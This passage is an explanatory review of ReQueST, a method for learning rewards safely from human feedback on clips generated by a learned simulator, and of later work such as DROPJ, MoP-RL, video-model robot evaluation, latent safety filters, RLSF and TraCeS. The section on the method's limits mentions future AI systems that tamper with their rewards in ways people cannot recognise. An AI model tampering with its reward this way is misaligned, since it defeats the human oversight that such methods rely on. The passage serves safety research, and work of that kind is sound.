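ReQueST needs many hours of safe recordings that cover the situations the agent might meet. In the apple arena, 20 contractors could share the work, because almost anyone can steer around a small room. Rahtz and colleagues give helicopter flight as a harder case, since only a few experts can fly safely. Aerobatics is harder still, because a helicopter behaves differently during a manoeuvre, so the experts would have to perform the manoeuvres themselves. That would remove one advantage of ReQueST, which is that nobody has to demonstrate the task. The researchers suggest that pretraining on unlabelled data might reduce the problem for some tasks.

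The method also depends partly on near-unsafe states, in which a person can see danger coming. At the cliff edge, the contractors' −10 marks gave the agent a safety margin. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor has no such margin, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises to porcelain. This may work, because the simulator only has to predict that the cup falls, and the person watching already knows that porcelain breaks on stone. They also suggest that an agent with a strong reward for carrying the cup properly might never come close to dropping it, though they admit that this won't always work. In the blocks arenas, the hazards are on the way to the apples, so the agent needs a penalty for approaching them.

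Finally, people must be able to recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider region around it, in a blurry simulated clip. Rahtz and colleagues think this is reasonable for tasks of current practical interest. They are less confident about future AI systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways that are harmful precisely because people can't recognise them. The 2019 paper adds that users may be unable to judge how well an agent is making long-term decisions, such as how to manage public transit or which sequence of drug treatments to choose. Both papers point to scalable oversight, research on helping people evaluate behaviour too complex for them to judge unaided, as a possible way to address these problems.

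### The case against the alternatives

Rahtz and colleagues argue that ReQueST has advantages over imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning and constrained reinforcement learning, but they did not test it against any of them.

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations limits its performance. ReQueST's agent plans its own actions, so it could in principle outperform people. It also doesn't need demonstrations of the task, but it needs more data overall because the recordings have to cover the whole environment. In the experiment, the agent missed a third of the apples, so there is no evidence of superhuman performance. An imitation learner trained on 160 hours of careful apple collecting might have eaten more apples.

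Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recordings. People could sketch rewards on some of the recordings, as Cabi and colleagues had them do for robots. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to use data less efficiently, because the agent would have reward information only about recorded behaviour. But sketching on real footage would have avoided the shimmering apples. Rahtz and colleagues also object that without a simulator, nobody could estimate the agent's safety before running it in the real environment. This is a weak argument for ReQueST as it stood in 2022, because its learned simulator could not provide that estimate either.

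Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward while violating a constraint as little as possible. The constraint is a separate function that marks unsafe behaviour, and programmers usually write it by hand. Rahtz and colleagues say that a version with a learned constraint would make an "invaluable comparison", but again object that nobody could safely evaluate such an agent without a simulator. They had a simulator for the apple task, though. They let R2D2 fall off the edge of the Unity arena hundreds of times, and they could have tested a constrained agent there too.

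## Later tests and better learned simulators

In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST with another method for learning safely from people, a comparison Rahtz and colleagues had not made. They used Car Racing, the driving game from the 2019 paper. Their own method, DROPJ, follows the same overall plan as ReQueST but differs in how it obtains the clips and in the questions people answer about them.

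### Driving inside the simulator

ReQueST uses an optimiser to create the clips, whereas DROPJ has a person create them by steering a simulated car with the arrow keys while the dynamics model generates each new frame. The person explores freely and sometimes drives onto the grass on purpose, since driving in a simulation can't cause real harm.

The program then shows the person random pairs of 20-step clips from this play, and the person marks each clip as safe or unsafe. If only one is safe, the program records it as preferred, and if neither is, it records a tie. If both are safe, the person chooses between them, usually picking the clip in which the car covers more road.

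The reward model learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the total predicted rewards of two clips, $R_A$ and $R_B$, into the probability that a person prefers clip A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Training moves this probability towards a target $\mu$. The target is 1 if the person preferred A because B was unsafe, and 0.75 if they preferred it for any other reason. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the reason a justification. Taken alone, a pair matches its target when

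$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For $\mu = 0.75$ the difference is about 1.1, so training stops separating two safe clips once the better one leads by that much. For $\mu = 1$ no finite difference is enough, and training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's predicted reward. The paper states as a theorem that reward models trained this way put safety first, but the proof shows only that safety answers affect the reward model more strongly while its predictions are uncertain.

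Small changes to the targets visibly change the agent's behavior. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, each hazard had its own target. Lowering the targets for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98, which caps the difference at about 3.9, made the agent avoid grass more carefully but hit potholes and cars more often. Lowering the target for cars alone also made it hit more potholes, because collisions pushed the agent's car into them.

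### DROPJ against ReQueST

To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers added an intermediate method, DROS. In DROS, the person plays inside the simulator, as in DROPJ, but labels single steps as good, unsafe or neutral, as in ReQueST. All the feedback came from people, most of it from one labeller, and each trained agent drove ten test episodes.

ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise one 50-step query. It reached its highest return with 2,205 labels on 45 clips, and its best combination of return and time on grass with 3,675 labels on 75 clips. These are the times for the best model of each method, judged on both measures:

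| Method | Making the clips | Giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 242 minutes of computing | 102 minutes |
| DROS | 5 minutes of play | 61 minutes |
| DROPJ | 5 minutes of play | 66 minutes |

Kazantzidis and colleagues count the computing time as time the person spends waiting. Some of this waiting is avoidable, because several machines can synthesise a batch of clips while the person does something else. The computation is still necessary, though, and longer clips and more complicated actions require more of it.

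The played clips were also more varied. They averaged 25.6 on a score that rises as the frames within a clip become less alike, while ReQueST's averaged 14.4. A map of all the frames showed the played clips spread widely and ReQueST's in tight clusters, though a few regions appeared only in ReQueST's clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these were rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise. This is too quick for a safety method, since a rare situation may be the one that causes an accident. A person playing also can't know which behaviour the reward model currently overrates, whereas ReQueST's high-reward queries are designed to find it. Kazantzidis and colleagues do suggest combining the two methods, starting with play and then adding a few rounds of optimised queries.

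DROS earned a higher return than ReQueST at every number of labels. Between the best models, however, the difference in return was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and there was no difference in time on grass. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, made a stronger claim, reporting significant differences in return between ReQueST and every other method. The evidence for changing the feedback is stronger, since DROPJ beat DROS on both return (p = 0.0002) and time on grass (p = 0.015).

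The justifications made the agent safer but somewhat slower. DROPJ's agent earned an average return of 2,097 and never touched the grass. When all preferences had equal targets, the return rose to 2,423, but the car spent 6.3% of its time on grass. A standard agent trained in the real game with the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but only after roughly 50,000 steps on grass.

Time on grass is not an entirely fair measure of ReQueST. The reward model for ReQueST and DROS scored a good step 10 and an unsafe step −1, in line with the 2019 scoring for this game. With those scores, the planner would accept a step that was nine times as likely to be unsafe as good. A heavier penalty might have made the agent drive more carefully, but the researchers did not report testing one.

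The comparison also used the 2019 version of ReQueST, in a game seen from above and without reward sketches, which had worked far better than sparse labels in the apple task. The simulator learned from 600 episodes that Kazantzidis and colleagues had played themselves, mostly carefully but with some deliberately unsafe driving. They report zero unsafe states in training, but that figure excludes these recordings, whereas Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' falls. For a hazard such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues would record behaviour near the edge instead of deliberately unsafe behaviour. They name a robot navigating a laboratory as a next step.

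A side experiment suggests that an imperfect simulator can be good enough. The researchers retrained the simulator on only 25 episodes, after which it could barely generate a turn, yet the agents still drove reasonably well. With 10 episodes, their driving broke down. The simulator apparently needed to get only a few things right, above all the difference between road and grass. That difference is easier to capture than a distant apple because grass fills much of most frames. Performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the colours of both road and grass.

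Labellers could skip a clip that the simulator had garbled, whereas the contractors in the apple task had to draw a score of 0 for it. When a second person answered the same 600 DROPJ questions, both people skipped 172 of them, partly for this reason. Among the pairs that both people answered and that included an unsafe clip, they disagreed on only 2%. DROPJ's time on grass stayed about the same when up to 10% of such answers were wrong, but the method failed when more than 15% were.

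### Preferences over imagined clips

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoP-RL, an earlier descendant of ReQueST that already used preferences. Its planner generates imagined trajectories as it improves an action sequence over several rounds, and MoP-RL reuses these as clips to avoid a separate optimisation for each query. It then picks the pairs of clips for which a preference should give the most information about the reward.

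In a maze seen through images, MoP-RL reached the goal in 25% of tests, and in 69% when it was also given ten demonstrations. PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences without a dynamics model, never reached it. A program supplied all the preferences and made no mistakes.

Liu and colleagues cite ReQueST but did not test against it. They argue that labelling every state is more work than comparing whole clips, and the later driving experiment partly supports this. Giving a preference in that experiment took about four times as long as giving a single label, but the preference methods performed better after 20 minutes of feedback. Liu and colleagues also say their method differs from ReQueST because it uses the reward learned so far to create queries, but ReQueST's high-reward and low-reward queries do this too.

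MoP-RL is less of an advance on safety. Its dynamics model learned from random movement or from an agent rewarded for seeking unfamiliar states, and such a reward could lead an agent over a cliff edge. The agent also kept acting in the environment while it learned the reward.

### Testing robots in a video model

Rahtz and colleagues hoped that better video models would let developers check an agent in a learned simulator before deploying it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with a two-armed robot, though they do not cite ReQueST.

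The researchers started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. The resulting simulator takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates what four cameras would show. They ran eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks in the simulator and compared the outcomes with those of more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

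The simulator ranked the policies accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. To measure ranking errors, the researchers used

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. A wrong order matters little if the two policies are almost equally good, and this score takes that into account. The researchers also used it to compare conditions for a single policy. They edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to handle, then built matching real scenes. For their strongest policy, the score across these four changes was 0.06, so the worst ranking errors averaged six percentage points of success.

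This is a great improvement on ReQueST's simulator, in which apples flicker. But all eight policies had learned from recordings of real robots, not inside the video model, so they could not learn to exploit its errors. ReQueST's planner searches its simulator for high-scoring futures every time it plans, and searching the video model that way would be a harder test of it.

To test safety, the researchers generated scenes with hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut the lid on a pair of scissors when told to close a laptop. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

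These are successful predictions, but Choromanski and colleagues do not report how often predicted accidents happened or how many real accidents the simulator missed. The number of missed accidents is what a developer most needs to know when deciding whether to deploy a robot. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, about half the length of an apple episode played by a contractor, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more remained unsolved.

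### Learning and staying safe in imagination

Learned simulators have also become good enough for long tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft using only recorded play. The agent practised entirely inside its simulator. This simulator has 2 billion parameters, 40 times as many as ReQueST's simulator for the apple task. An earlier Dreamer, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had collected diamonds by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps.

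Dreamer 4 also outperformed agents that copied the recorded behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues had argued, but not tested, that an agent with a learned simulator can do better than imitation, and this result supports them. However, collecting diamonds is a test of skill rather than safety, and a player who dies in Minecraft can start again.

A separate line of work uses learned simulators specifically to prevent accidents. A latent safety filter is a second controller that takes over when the first is about to get into trouble. It works on the latent state $z$, the simulator's compressed description of the situation. A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each state a margin $l(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out, the filter then learns a safety value:

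$$V(z_t) = \min\{\, l(z_t),\; \max_a V(z_{t+1}) \,\}$$

Suppose a car is skidding ten metres from a cliff, so its margin is 10, but even the best action leads to a value of −1. The minimum is −1, so the car will go over whatever the driver does. The filter has to act earlier, while $V$ is still above a chosen threshold. Taking the minimum also rules out accepting time near a hazard in exchange for a bonus for apples, as ReQueST's planner could.

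*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used such filters to stop a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over objects. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the danger with an image while the robot is running, so a new hazard doesn't necessarily require training a new filter.

Learned simulators can be wrong about dangers missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trained a simulator on data in which a robot never entered the failure region. When the simulated robot drove into that region, the simulator showed it teleporting to safety. A planner that trusted this prediction would have no reason to avoid the region.

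The apple agent stayed safe even when its simulator was trained only on recordings without accidents, but it could turn back near the edge before the simulator had to predict a fall. If a hazard gave no warning, the simulator's prediction of what lies beyond it would matter much more.

Planning in imagination doesn't always remove the need for risky data either. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) use a learned simulator to train a controller to avoid unsafe actions, but they first train the simulator on 30,000 random steps taken in the environment.

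### Learning a safety constraint from feedback

Rahtz and colleagues also wanted a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning in which people's feedback supplies the constraint. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, developed a method of this kind called RLSF. The task reward is known, and an evaluator marks a segment of behaviour unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The method gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the result. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe is

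$$p = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. A harmless step that occurs 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones gets 0.25, so the agent treats it as unsafe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the errors all go in this cautious direction, because a truly unsafe step can never occur in a safe segment.

RLSF was tested in simulation, with a script supplying all the feedback. In 7 of 11 tasks, it reached about 80% of the best performance of an agent that knew the true constraint. A constraint learned with one simulated robot also worked for training another with a different body.

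*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) needs only a judgement of whether a whole trajectory, or its beginning, is acceptable. Its model splits the probability that the trajectory is acceptable into one factor per step, and each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor. A step with a factor of 0.99 has a cost of 0.01 and a step with a factor of 0.2 has a cost of 1.6, so most of the cost falls where the trouble probably began. In the main comparison, TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit on all eight tasks and RLSF on seven. TraCeS used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six of the eight, but still needed at least 2,700 on each. In a small test with 100 human-labelled trajectories per run, it also broke the constraint less often than RLSF.

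Neither method provides the comparison that Rahtz and colleagues had in mind. Both collect feedback on what the agent has actually done, so the agent has accidents while it learns. In RLSF's driving tasks, the evaluator had to judge single steps because the untrained agent was so unsafe that almost any long segment would have counted as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues do not cite ReQueST, and Low and colleagues do not discuss it among related methods.

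A closer comparison would use a constraint learned from imagined clips. DROPJ already collects the right data, judgments of whether each clip is safe, but it combines them into a single reward, so the planner can still accept less safety in exchange for more progress along the road.
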